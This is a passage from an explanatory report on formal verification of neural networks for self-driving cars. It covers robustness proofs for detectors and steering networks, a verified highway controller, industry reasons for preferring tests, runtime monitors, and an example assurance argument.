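Some of the figures also count neurons, while others count parameters. A parameter is usually the weight of one connection, and a network has far more connections than neurons. The aircraft networks each have 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. The 68 million in the table also counts parameters, so reading it as neurons or "nodes" would greatly overstate what the tool did. Only five of that network's inputs vary. One sets the distance to a vehicle, and the other four describe the surroundings. The first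 part of the network generates a camera image from these five numbers, and the second part estimates the distance from the image. The property is that the estimate stays close to the distance set by the input.

Neither count predicts well how hard a proof will be. Another task in the competition uses a network rewritten to compute exactly the same function with more neurons whose sign is uncertain, which makes the same property harder to prove. The allowed change to the input also matters. If only one pixel of a photograph can change, most neurons in even a huge network keep their sign, so the tool has few neurons to split, but a much smaller network may be too difficult if every pixel can change.

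### Object detection and segmentation

The YOLO result is the most relevant to a car's perception component. The network divides a 52-by-52-pixel image into a grid of 169 cells and proposes five boxes for each, 845 in total. The property holds if at least one box still reports the original object with enough confidence after any permitted change to the image. The 66 proofs are an advance over proofs about classifying a close-up picture of a single sign.

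The property is weaker than a safety requirement for a detector, though. It allows any number of false boxes, and it applies to the raw output, before other software discards duplicates. The task is also easier than a real one, because the developers trained the network to resist disturbances and a 640 by 480 camera image has more than 100 times as many pixels as the network's input. In the competition's only task with an input of about that size, the tools found counterexamples to all six properties and proved none. At this scale, finding a counterexample is much easier than proving a property, because running the network many times on well-chosen inputs can be enough.

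Randomised smoothing, an alternative for large detectors, runs the detector on many noisy copies of an image and combines the outputs. *LipSSD* describes a version that takes the median and gives guarantees for both the positions and the labels of boxes. The guarantees apply to the combined output, so the car would have to run its detector many times per frame to benefit from them.

Verification is less advanced for segmentation networks, which label every pixel as road, car, pavement and so on. NNV, one of the competing tools, has a method for them. For larger networks, its developers also offer a statistical method, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. Ladner and colleagues describe no segmentation tasks, so there is no comparable result. The requirement is also difficult to write, because a few pixels can change label harmlessly at the edge of a kerb, but the same number in the middle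 of the lane could be a child's foot.

### Steering in conditions between the tested ones

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied formal verification to networks that steer a simulated car directly from camera images. For each of two roads, a highway and an urban arterial road, they trained one network in clear conditions only and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons. The researchers kept them small to make verification feasible, and trained them to imitate a larger network. The car drives at a constant 20 miles per hour, and the network controls only the steering.

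The main idea is to describe a disturbance with a single number. The researchers rendered the same camera position twice, in clear conditions and, for example, in fog. They then considered every blend of the two images:

$$x(s)=x_{\text{clear}}+s\,(x_{\text{fog}}-x_{\text{clear}}),\qquad 0\le s\le 1.$$

The image is clear at *s* = 0 and has the full fog at *s* = 1, so the verifier handles one unknown number instead of thousands of independent pixels. It uses the linear relaxation described earlier and cuts the range of *s* into 16 pieces. With only four pieces, one of the bounds was 1.07 times the limit, so it did not prove that the limit holds.

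The limit comes from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. At speed *v* and with wheelbase *L*, a constant steering error δ moves the car sideways in *T* seconds by about

$$\frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\delta.$$

With *v* = 8.94 metres per second, *L* = 3.005 metres and *T* = 1.85 seconds, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees uses up the whole margin. The property to prove is that fog, night or low sun never changes the steering by more than this on average along the route, even if the strength *s* differs at every camera position. The arterial road has 133 positions, so testing just ten strengths at each would require 10¹³³ combinations. The verifier covers all of them in a few minutes on one graphics processor.

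The researchers compared each result with laps driven at the full strength of the disturbance:

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | proved, stayed in lane | not proved, left lane | not proved, left lane |
| Highway, all conditions | proved, stayed in lane | proved, stayed in lane | proved, stayed in lane |
| Arterial, clear only | not proved, left lane | not proved, left lane | not proved, left lane |
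| Arterial, all conditions | not proved, stayed in lane | not proved, stayed in lane | proved, stayed in lane |

The verdicts match the driving in 10 of the 12 cases. The six highway matches are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers chose the value of *T* from the highway laps. They say these verdicts hold for a fairly wide range of values, and they used the same *T* on the arterial road. In the two cases that don't match, the verifier found actual patterns of fog or darkness, varying from one position to the next, that push the average steering past the limit, so no sound tool could have proved the property. A normal lap has the same fog everywhere, so it would not reveal the problem.

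For the arterial network trained only in clear conditions, the average steering change was 0.69 of the limit in full fog but 1.01 at *s* = 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 of the limit at full strength and 1.87 at *s* = 0.60. A developer who checked only the full-strength images would have approved the network in both conditions.

These intermediate strengths can't explain why the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions, although Ghalan and colleagues say they do. The car drove those laps at full strength, where the average change was within the limit, so the property must have missed something. Steering errors to the left and right may have cancelled out in the average, even if one of them lasted long enough to take the car out of its lane. The researchers have not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths to test the failures predicted there.

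The property also covers only the error that a disturbance such as fog or shadow adds, not the car's total error, so proving it does not prove that the car will stay in its lane. For low sun on the arterial road, the property was proved for the network trained in all conditions, but the car was still as much as 0.67 metres from the centre of its lane, which is the entire margin.

A proof that covers every blend of a clear image and a foggy one may not cover all the images that weather between clear air and full fog would produce. Suppose that in full fog an object 20 metres away keeps 50% of its contrast and one 80 metres away keeps 6%. In fog half as dense, they would keep 71% and 25%. In an equal blend of the clear and foggy images, they keep 75% and 53%, so the distant object has about twice the contrast it should have.

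The researchers first tried a standard formula for fog, and its images matched the simulator's fairly well. But the network reacted much more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulated fog, so they used blends instead. DeepCert's haze formula may have the same problem. The researchers left out rain because the simulator draws it with a random element, which a blend of two fixed images can't represent.

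### A car controller with 14,917 counterexample regions

A controller receives perception's output, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars, rather than images. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied a network that makes a car brake, keep its speed or accelerate in a single lane of a simulated highway. The property to be verified was that the car never hits the one in front, however long the trip lasts.

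They divided the work into two parts. In the first, they used a theorem prover called KeYmaera X to establish which actions are safe in which situations, without considering any particular network. A crash is still avoidable if the car would stop behind the one in front even when the front car brakes as hard as possible:

$$x+\frac{v^2}{2b_{\min}}+\ell\;<\;x_f+\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}.$$

Here *x* and *v* are the car's position and speed, *x*_f and *v*_f are those of the front car, and ℓ is the length of a car. *b*_min is the weakest braking the car can rely on, and *b*_max is the strongest braking of the front car.

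Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second and are 5 metres long. If *b*_min is 5 and *b*_max is 8 metres per second squared, the car behind needs 90 metres to stop and the front car about 56. Their positions must then be at least 39 metres apart. If the controller may take up to a second before its next decision, the car behind could travel another 30 metres at the same speed before braking. Between 39 and 69 metres, braking is therefore the only safe choice.

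In the second part, a verifier called NCubeV looked for situations in which a crash was still avoidable but the network chose an unsafe action. Finding none would have given a proof of safety for trips of any length. NCubeV returned 14,917 regions of counterexamples in 3.6 hours. Each region is a set of inputs, so this figure doesn't measure the number of crashes or the failure rate. The researchers then used an example from each region to look for crashes in the simulator. They found 538 crashes in the simulator's normal traffic and 3,593 when the front car braked hard. Hard braking was rare in the normal traffic used to train the network.

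They then trained a second, smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons and more exposure to emergency braking. It drove 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash. By the 3/*n* rule, this puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on its crash rate for starting positions like those in the test. The verifier still found 11,059 regions of counterexamples, and examples from these regions led to 8,713 crashes when the front car braked. A small number of these crashes came from the simulator's coarse time steps, not the network. The number of regions is not a fair measure of improvement, because the second analysis covered up to five cars and the first only two.

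Writing the specification also exposed a mistake before any verifier ran. According to the case study's written description, choosing "brake" always slows a moving car. In the supplied simulator, choosing "brake" could make the car speed up, because it only lowered a target speed that might still be above the current one. The researchers had to train their own networks with the correct meaning of "brake".

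A manufacturer doesn't have to discard a network that fails such a check. Prebet and colleagues also used their safety rule as a monitor that replaces any unsafe action with a safe one, a protection that doesn't depend on a proof about the network. The first network, driving behind a braking car, crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without the monitor and in none with it.

The controller's safety rule is a short inequality because its inputs are physical quantities. ISO/IEC similarly notes that a developer can state a property for all possible inputs when each input has its own meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, but that this is harder when the inputs are things like single pixels. "The car ahead is less than 69 metres away" is a condition on one number for the controller, but for a camera network it describes a set of images that, like the set of foggy stop signs, nobody can define exactly.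 The steering study avoids this difficulty by starting from particular images and changing them in one specified way, so its proofs apply only to the places shown in those images.

The controller proof would also depend on perception, because it assumes that the positions and speeds are correct. If the camera network misses the car ahead, the controller receives the data for an empty road and may accelerate under its own rule.

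## Why has the car industry relied so little on proof?

Car companies rely on tests for perception networks mainly because nobody can state the most important requirements in exact mathematical terms, and because the networks are too large for most existing proof methods. These reasons are strong for camera networks but weak for small controllers and the simple software that checks a network's output. The lack of proof there probably has more to do with unfamiliar tools and with standards that don't require it. Companies publish only a small part of their safety evidence, so some may have unpublished proofs.

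### What companies disclose

Waymo's published methods for checking driving behaviour include hazard analysis, scenario-based verification and simulated deployments (Waymo, 2020). Its *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve criteria that the company applies before a major change, such as a new service area or vehicle. The criteria combine qualitative and quantitative evidence because Waymo considers no single measure sufficient. Motional, another robotaxi developer, lists road tests, closed-course tests, simulation, and verification and validation of safety-critical systems in its *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026).

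Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives more detail about perception. When a truck encounters debris in its lane, for example, specialists label the recording, and engineers check whether new versions of the perception software recognise the debris. People lying in the road are so rare that Aurora stages such scenes on test tracks to collect data.

None of these descriptions includes a proof about a perception network. Werling and colleagues also rely on statistics for BMW's networks, using field recordings and track experiments to estimate how well each sensor performs.

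This is only weak evidence that no company has such a proof. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) acknowledges that a safety case contains much more detail than companies usually disclose in their safety reports. When Aurora first published its safety case framework, it included only the top four levels of claims. A proof about one network would probably appear further down, next to the test results. But a company that had verified its pedestrian detector would have a good commercial reason to announce it.

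Surveys show that engineers in the industry know about formal methods and some use them. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed automotive engineers at the supplier Bosch for *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*. Of roughly 40 participants, 19 had used formal methods on automated driving. The study was about finding contradictions in specifications, so much of the participants' work with these methods may have concerned written requirements or ordinary software. People who already used formal methods may also have been more willing to take part.

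*Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) reports a summer 2017 survey of 49 practitioners in safety-critical industries, 20 of whom worked mainly on cars. Respondents rated how promising they found several ways of checking machine learning. The median answer was "moderately promising" for both formal methods and simulated test cases, but the most common answer for simulated tests was "extremely promising". These are old opinions from a small group of volunteers, but they suggest that practitioners had not dismissed proof before today's standards existed.

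### No formal definition of a pedestrian

Several authors have given this reason. Salay and Czarnecki raised it in 2018 as an obstacle to applying ISO 26262 to machine learning. In their guidance for the University of York, Khlaaf and Ryan wrote that the specifications of perception systems have no clear bounds, and that engineers cannot turn them into constraints to prove. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a car in an image, where it is unclear how anyone would formally specify that the car is there.

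Researchers therefore settle for proving something they can define, such as that small pixel changes do not alter the label. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) describes one attempt, in which the team could usually require robustness only around specific images and so had no real guarantees for unseen data.

But testers don't have a definition of a pedestrian either. They rely on a person's judgement about each image, recorded as a label, which is in effect a specification for one input. A proof of local robustness starts from the same label and assumes that it stays correct for every image in a set of altered versions of the original. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption if each pixel value changes by at most two steps out of 255, but it is false if the set includes haze thick enough to hide the pedestrian.

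An argument based on tests needs a similar assumption. The National Academies point out that developers can't collect data for every combination of inputs, so safety depends on the network behaving smoothly between the examples they have. Suppose a detector finds the same pedestrian in two photographs, one slightly brighter than the other. The developer assumes it would also find her at every brightness in between. A proof can check that assumption across the whole range, while further tests check only individual brightness levels within it.

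Labels for a representative sample let a developer estimate how often the detector misses pedestrians in general, but proofs about inputs close to the same images can't do this by themselves. The lack of a definition of a pedestrian therefore explains why nobody has proved that a network detects pedestrians, but not why there are no proofs about narrower properties.

Researchers may also have neglected how to write requirements. *Safely Entering the Deep* reviewed 64 papers on checking machine learning in safety-critical systems, and none of their solutions addressed requirements specification. In workshops with Swedish vehicle companies for the same project, some participants asked for a formal or semi-formal notation for safety requirements on neural networks. A partial specification of the kind Salay and Czarnecki proposed could require, for example, that a detected person never jumps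 20 metres between consecutive frames. This rule would exclude one kind of error, although a detector could satisfy it and still miss people.

### Pixel changes and the hazards on real roads

Khlaaf and Ryan also object that the regions around each image covered by researchers' proofs are arbitrary, and that it is unclear which safety claim such a proof would support. The National Academies add that changes in weather and other real conditions often can't be described as simple changes to an image.

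Most of the hazards that engineers look for under ISO 21448 involve scenes that differ from ordinary ones by more than small pixel changes, such as a child half hidden behind a parked van or a lorry lying on its side across the road. Small pixel changes are mainly a concern in deliberate attacks, which respondents to the 2017 survey considered slightly less urgent than the other challenges.

Engineers can describe haze, blur and lighting with one or two numbers, which makes some proofs about them possible. DeepCert provides proofs for haze around a single sign, and Ghalan and colleagues did so for fog, night and low sun along a simulated road. A safety engineer would list these as triggering conditions, even if the formulas used in the proofs only approximate them.

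Generative models might extend this approach to weather that no short formula describes. The National Academies suggest training a model to produce such changes and then verifying the perception network against them. Suppose a model *g* takes a dry road scene *x*₀ and five numbers *z* that control things like the density of the rain and the reflections on the road. The verifier treats *g* and the perception network *f* as one large network and tries to prove that

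$$\text{for every } z \in Z,\quad f\bigl(g(x_0,z)\bigr)\in A,$$

where *Z* is the permitted range of the five numbers and *A* the set of acceptable outputs. The proof then covers every rainy version of the scene that *g* can produce within that range.

The proof covers only pictures that *g* can produce. If the training pictures contained no drops on the lens, *g* may never draw any, and the proof would not apply to a camera with a wet lens. The developer can look for such gaps by checking whether some setting of *z* closely reproduces each picture in a set of real rainy ones. This check is again a test rather than a proof, and it needs real data from the rain.

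The objection is therefore strong against proofs about independent pixel changes and weaker against proofs about light and haze. Nobody has published a good reply to the objection as it applies to unfamiliar objects and hidden people.

### Networks that are too large or change too often

Network size is another reason. According to the National Academies, methods for proving robustness do not scale to large networks, so "verification is forced to rely on testing". They describe verification methods as orders of magnitude behind current perception models.

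That comparison is based partly on the 2023 verification competition. Since the 2026 results for a large photo classifier and a cut-down YOLO detector, it is no longer true that proofs work only on toy networks, but they still don't work on the full-size detectors in cars.

Car networks are also getting larger. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* describes a move from separate networks for each task to large unified models that take in sensor data and produce the car's path. Their size makes them harder to verify. They may also have no intermediate output, such as a list of detected pedestrians, that an engineer could state a property about.

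One response is to leave the network out of the proof and verify the system around it. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Păsăreanu, 2025) replaces the perception network with a small probabilistic model built from the network's measured performance in each kind of environment. Verification tools can then bound the chance that the whole system fails, even when conditions vary. The case studies are an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways and a simulated miniature racing car with lidar.

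Suppose a network misjudges a car's position in the lane in 2% of foggy test images. In the small model, perception is wrong 2% of the time in fog, however many parameters the real network has. Suppose also that the car leaves its lane only after three wrong outputs in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that three given outputs are all wrong is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. But consecutive frames look alike, so errors tend to come in runs. In the worst case, one wrong output means that the next two are also wrong, and the chance is close to 2%. A model that leaves out this dependence can give a misleading result even if the calculation is correct.

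Frequent changes to networks are a weaker explanation. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) reports interviews with 30 people who verify ordinary software and identifies the upkeep of proofs as an obstacle. Engineers often guide such proofs by hand and have to repair them when the code changes. Extending this finding to neural networks is an inference, and a doubtful one, because most network verifiers run automatically. At 40 seconds each, a thousand proofs take about 11 hours on one computer, so a developer could repeat them overnight for each new version.

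Tests also need repeating when the software changes. BMW's engineers record their track experiments so that they can run new software on the old sensor data without driving the tests again. A company could add proofs to the same routine if the verifier can handle the network.

The difference between the verified network and the one running in the car may be a more serious problem. Szász (2025), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, a presentation linked to the car supplier Continental, warns that a verifier may assume different numerical conditions from those in production, and that an attacker could exploit this. For example, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds 16,777,216 + 1 back to 16,777,216, so a chip that adds the 1 before subtracting 16,777,216 gets 0, while one that subtracts first gets 1. Someone could build a network that behaves well only when the chip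 uses a particular order. The developer therefore has to verify the calculation the car's chip performs, or leave enough margin for every order of addition.

### Several sensors and a tracker

A car with several sensors may not need its camera network to be right every time, so a guarantee about that network alone may be worth little. This explanation is mostly inference. Participants in the Swedish workshops treated safety as a property of the whole system, but they did not give that as a reason to avoid proofs.

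BMW's simplified example of three sensors shows how large the effect can be. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian, and the estimated chance of failure is about 11 in a million. Suppose the camera is the sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters, so that its estimated miss probability is 1/1002. If a proof showed that the camera network never misses anyone, the estimate would fall only to

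$$p_2p_3=\frac{2}{1002}\cdot\frac{3}{1002}\approx 6\times10^{-6}.$$

Even a perfect camera network would not quite halve the estimated risk.

The result changes if sensors fail together. According to Werling and colleagues, radar and lidar software sometimes has difficulty separating stationary objects from the background, so both are more likely to miss the same object. If both miss it in one encounter in 1,000, the car fails in about 1,000 encounters per million, even with a perfect camera, because braking requires two sensors to detect the object.

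If the developer could instead guarantee that the lidar software doesn't share this weakness, the estimate would drop to about 14 in a million. A guarantee about a single component can therefore be valuable if it covers a condition in which other components also fail. Developers who choose a property because it is easy to prove are unlikely to cover such a condition.

BMW's framework raises another difficulty, since a proof usually gives a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a property requires the network to detect a stationary car at 50 metres. A network that detects it at 48 metres violates the property, although the vehicle using it could still brake hard and avoid a crash or reduce its severity. Werling and colleagues consider pass/fail results too pessimistic, so they measure the detection distance itself. A verifier could instead prove a lower bound on the distance, but the developer would still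 need statistics to estimate the risk from that bound.

### Standards that permit proof without asking for it

ISO has explained why ISO/PAS 8800 avoids detailed requirements, citing the speed of change in the field, and Koopman has given a similar explanation for UL 4600. Both explanations concern fixed methods in general, so it is an inference that leaving methods open has kept formal verification out of use.

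One plausible reason is that ISO/PAS 8800 requires tests, and a safety team with a fixed budget will first do the work that the standard requires. Werling and colleagues also report that the implementation methods in ISO/PAS 8800, unlike those in ISO 26262, do not vary with the integrity level. The standard therefore does not recommend a stronger method, such as proof, for the most dangerous functions.

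Standards also tend to follow practice. *Safely Entering the Deep* describes safety standards as a record of the best available practices, which necessarily lag behind research. Companies won't start using proofs, and committees won't start asking for them, if each waits for the other to act first.

BMW's approach is evidence against this explanation. Its engineers had to go beyond the existing standards and were free to choose proof for their networks, but the framework they published relies on statistics. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), from the University of Warwick and the driving-software company Wayve, also consider it difficult to justify the safety of an end-to-end driving network by standards alone. They describe many safety arguments as inherently statistical. Developers who already have to go beyond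 the standards could include proofs, so the permissive wording can't be the main reason they leave them out.

If ISO/PAS 8800 required developers to explain why they had not used formal verification, the requirement would probably still change their behaviour where a proof is easy. For a controller with five inputs, many would find it simpler to run the verification tool than to write the explanation.

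### Unfamiliar methods and few specialists

Practitioners have named this obstacle. In the Bosch study, Kaleeswaran and colleagues start from the problem that formal methods are hard to use and their results are hard for engineers to understand. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* used interviews and identified the high level of expertise that proofs require. Both studies concern formal methods in general.

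In the 2024 navigation project, the team found neural network verification tools difficult to install, partly because some depended on outdated software, and often had to convert its data and network into another format. Most of the tools' examples were for classifiers. A car controller usually produces a number, such as a steering angle or an acceleration, so its developers would have had fewer examples to copy.

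A failed proof can also be hard to act on. Salay and Czarnecki note that people need to understand an implementation to interpret the results of formal verification. Suppose a verifier returns an image in which a few hundred pixels have changed slightly and the detector misses a cyclist. An engineer could trace a failure in ordinary code to a faulty line, but can't trace this one to a particular parameter. The engineer can add the image to the training data, but can't be sure that retraining will prevent similar failures.

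The car industry is much more familiar with tests than with proofs. Car companies already have test tracks, recordings, simulators and people who know how to use them. An assessor can watch a video in which the network misses a pedestrian and understand the failure at once. To assess a proof, they have to judge the property, the model of the network and the verification tool, and few people have experience with all three.

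The skills shortage may be easing. NVIDIA has an inspection lab whose accreditation covers ISO/PAS 8800, although this does not show that its staff can assess a formal proof. AI coding assistants also make verification tools quicker to write, as Vibecheck's second place in the 2026 competition suggests. Large car companies could also hire specialists if they expected proofs to save enough testing or win approval for a product. Lack of skill therefore looks like a secondary cause for perception networks, where proofs would not yet be of much use, and a better explanation for small controllers, where they could be.

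### Controllers with few inputs

Most of these objections are much weaker when a network receives a few physical quantities, such as distance and speed, instead of an image. Engineers can write an exact rule about those quantities, and the network can be small. Khlaaf and Ryan considered verification promising for functions of this kind, which have a clear specification and which engineers could also write as conventional software.

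Even under that last condition, a company might use a network because a trained controller drives more smoothly, or because the network replaces a lookup table that takes up too much memory. But a company that values certainty may write conventional code instead, which would reduce the number of networks worth verifying.

Some managers may also prefer not to commission verification because it could delay a release. Verification is most useful when it finds a problem, as it did with the highway controllers that Prebet and colleagues studied, but the manufacturer then needs time to retrain the network or add a safeguard.

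### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is software that checks a system while it runs and intervenes if the system breaks a rule. Monitors are good candidates for proof because they can be short conventional programs, even when the network is enormous. Participants in the Swedish workshops discussed a "safety cage" that checks whether an input resembles the training data. If the input does not, the car switches to a simpler mode without machine learning.

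The switching logic of such a cage is easy to verify, but its ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs is not. The National Academies warn that novelty detectors are never perfect. Even if a proof shows that the car always changes mode within 100 milliseconds of an alarm, the car could still drive on if the detector misses an unfamiliar input and raises no alarm.

The small program that counts the sensors' votes in BMW's example is much easier to check, because three yes-or-no inputs give only eight cases. Suppose the program counts a sensor's vote only after that sensor has reported an obstacle in three consecutive cycles. Each sensor then needs a counter from 0 to 3, which gives 64 combinations of counters and, with eight possible inputs for each, 512 possible steps. A tool can check them all instantly and prove that the car always responds when two sensors have both reported an obstacle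 for three consecutive cycles.

Werling and colleagues instead describe static code analysis and tests that execute every line and branch of this program. They follow the ISO 26262 measures for integrity level B. The standard does not recommend formal verification at that level, so a team can follow it closely and still prove nothing about a component that would be easy to verify.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, generate monitors from formal rules. One rule requires that once a pedestrian detector has recognised someone within 30 metres ahead, its confidence stays above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while that person remains in the area. They tested the monitor with the YOLOv4 detector in a driving simulator, using 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians.

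The detector broke the safety requirement in 31 of the difficult scenarios, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector. Because the sample contains only 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 79%. The monitor gave no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios, but the true false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6% per scenario. If a scenario lasts one minute, even a 1% rate would make the car react without cause about once every 100 minutes.

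In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a rule that no real pedestrian may receive the label "statue". This works in a simulator, where every object's identity is known, but a car on the road can't apply it, because it would first have to identify the object as a person. The car could instead check that anything labelled a statue doesn't move. This would catch a walking person with the wrong label, but not one standing still at the kerb.

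The rule is the formal part of this method, and a program generates the monitor's code from it. The researchers tested that code by comparing its output with a separate evaluation. Proving that the code follows the rule would be a modest further step, but it would not show that the rule covers every dangerous error, as the statue example demonstrates.

Proof also suits the ordinary code around a network. Khlaaf and Ryan ran a conventional analysis tool on the source code of YOLO and found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero in the training code, and a conflict that could corrupt a live camera image. Such faults can make a well-trained network fail, and established methods can find many of them without analysing the trained parameters.

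### Brightness and contrast

For camera networks, changes in brightness and contrast are the most practical place to start. Two numbers describe a uniform change, and an image of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian after a moderate one. The camera's supplier can also measure how far its exposure control drifts, so the proof can cover a measured range instead of an arbitrary one.

Network size is still an obstacle to proof, so a company could start by proving properties of a small classifier for cropped pictures of signs or traffic lights, as in the two-step design for the stop-sign detector, and test the rest.

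### A proof inside an assurance argument

Suppose a small network sets a car's acceleration in traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. Its inputs are the gap *d* in metres to the car ahead and the speeds, in metres per second, of the car itself (*v*) and the car ahead (*w*). Its output *u* is the requested acceleration, which is negative for braking.

The developer wants to claim that the network requests braking of at least 2 metres per second squared whenever the car is too close to a vehicle that is not pulling away. The car is too close when the gap is less than the distance it covers in one second plus 2 metres, which comes to 17 metres at a speed of 15 metres per second.

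The network receives measurements, which may be slightly wrong. Suppose each gap measurement is within 1 metre of the truth and each speed within 0.5 metres per second. The measured gap could be 1 metre too large and the car's measured speed 0.5 too low, so the proof needs an extra 1.5 metres. The two speed errors could also make the car ahead appear up to 1 metre per second faster than it is, relative to the car behind. In terms of the measured values, the property is therefore

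$$d_m < v_m+3.5\ \text{ and }\ w_m\le v_m+1\quad\Rightarrow\quad u\le -2,$$

for gaps from 0 to 100 metres and speeds from 0 to 17 metres per second. Measurements that fall slightly outside these ranges need a separate rule, such as setting them to the nearest limit. At a measured speed of 15 metres per second, the network must brake at any measured gap below 18.5 metres.

The developer could write the argument as follows:

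| Part | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In traffic jams, the network requests braking of at least 2 m/s² when the car is too close to a vehicle that is not faster | The proof, if all the assumptions hold |
| Evidence | The verifier's result, with the exact network file, property, input ranges and tool version | A second tool repeats the analysis |
| Assumption about sensors | The gap is within 1 metre and each speed within 0.5 m/s of the truth | Track tests against more accurate instruments |
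| Assumption about the computer | The car's chip gives the same output as the verified model, apart from small rounding errors | Comparison on the car's hardware, and a proof with a stricter limit, such as −2.1 |
| Assumption about perception | The system reports the vehicle ahead | Measured miss rates in rain, at night and for unusual vehicles |
| Assumption about the rule | Braking at this distance is enough, or a separate emergency brake takes over | Hazard analysis, simulation and track tests |

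The proof supports the claim only if the assumptions hold, and tests support most of them. The rule may be inadequate when the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, since a one-second gap and gentle braking would not prevent a collision. The top-level claim that the car avoids collisions therefore also depends on the emergency brake, which needs its own evidence.

Reviewers also need a reason to trust each piece of evidence. A confidence argument gives that reason, for example by explaining why the recordings behind the miss rates in the table represent real traffic. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024) lists work on both kinds of evidence in this example. Simon Burton and colleagues wrote about confidence arguments for evidence of machine-learning performance in automated driving, and Chaki and colleagues wrote about assurance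 cases that use proofs as evidence.

ISO/PAS 8800 still requires the developer to test the controller itself. With three inputs and steps of 0.1 for each, a complete grid has about 29 million points, and a computer could quickly run a small network on all of them. Testing the whole grid comes close to what a proof provides, though the proof also covers the values between the points. With six inputs and the same steps, the grid would be far too large to run, so a proof would add much more. The integrated car also needs tests of things the property leaves out, such as the delay before the brakes respond, wet roads and vehicles that cut in.

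If the verifier finds a counterexample, the developer can retrain the network, restrict its speed range, or add a monitor that replaces the output with −2 whenever the car is too close. The monitor needs only a few lines of code, and the developer can prove the same property for it more easily than for the network.

After release, the company can use safety performance indicators to check the assumptions. It could compare the radar and camera estimates of the gap and count how often they differ by more than 2 metres, since at least one must then be off by more than 1 metre. Frequent disagreements would mean the sensor assumption is false for some cars. The theorem would remain correct, but the company could no longer use it to support the claim for those cars until it repaired the sensors or repeated the proof assuming a larger sensor error.
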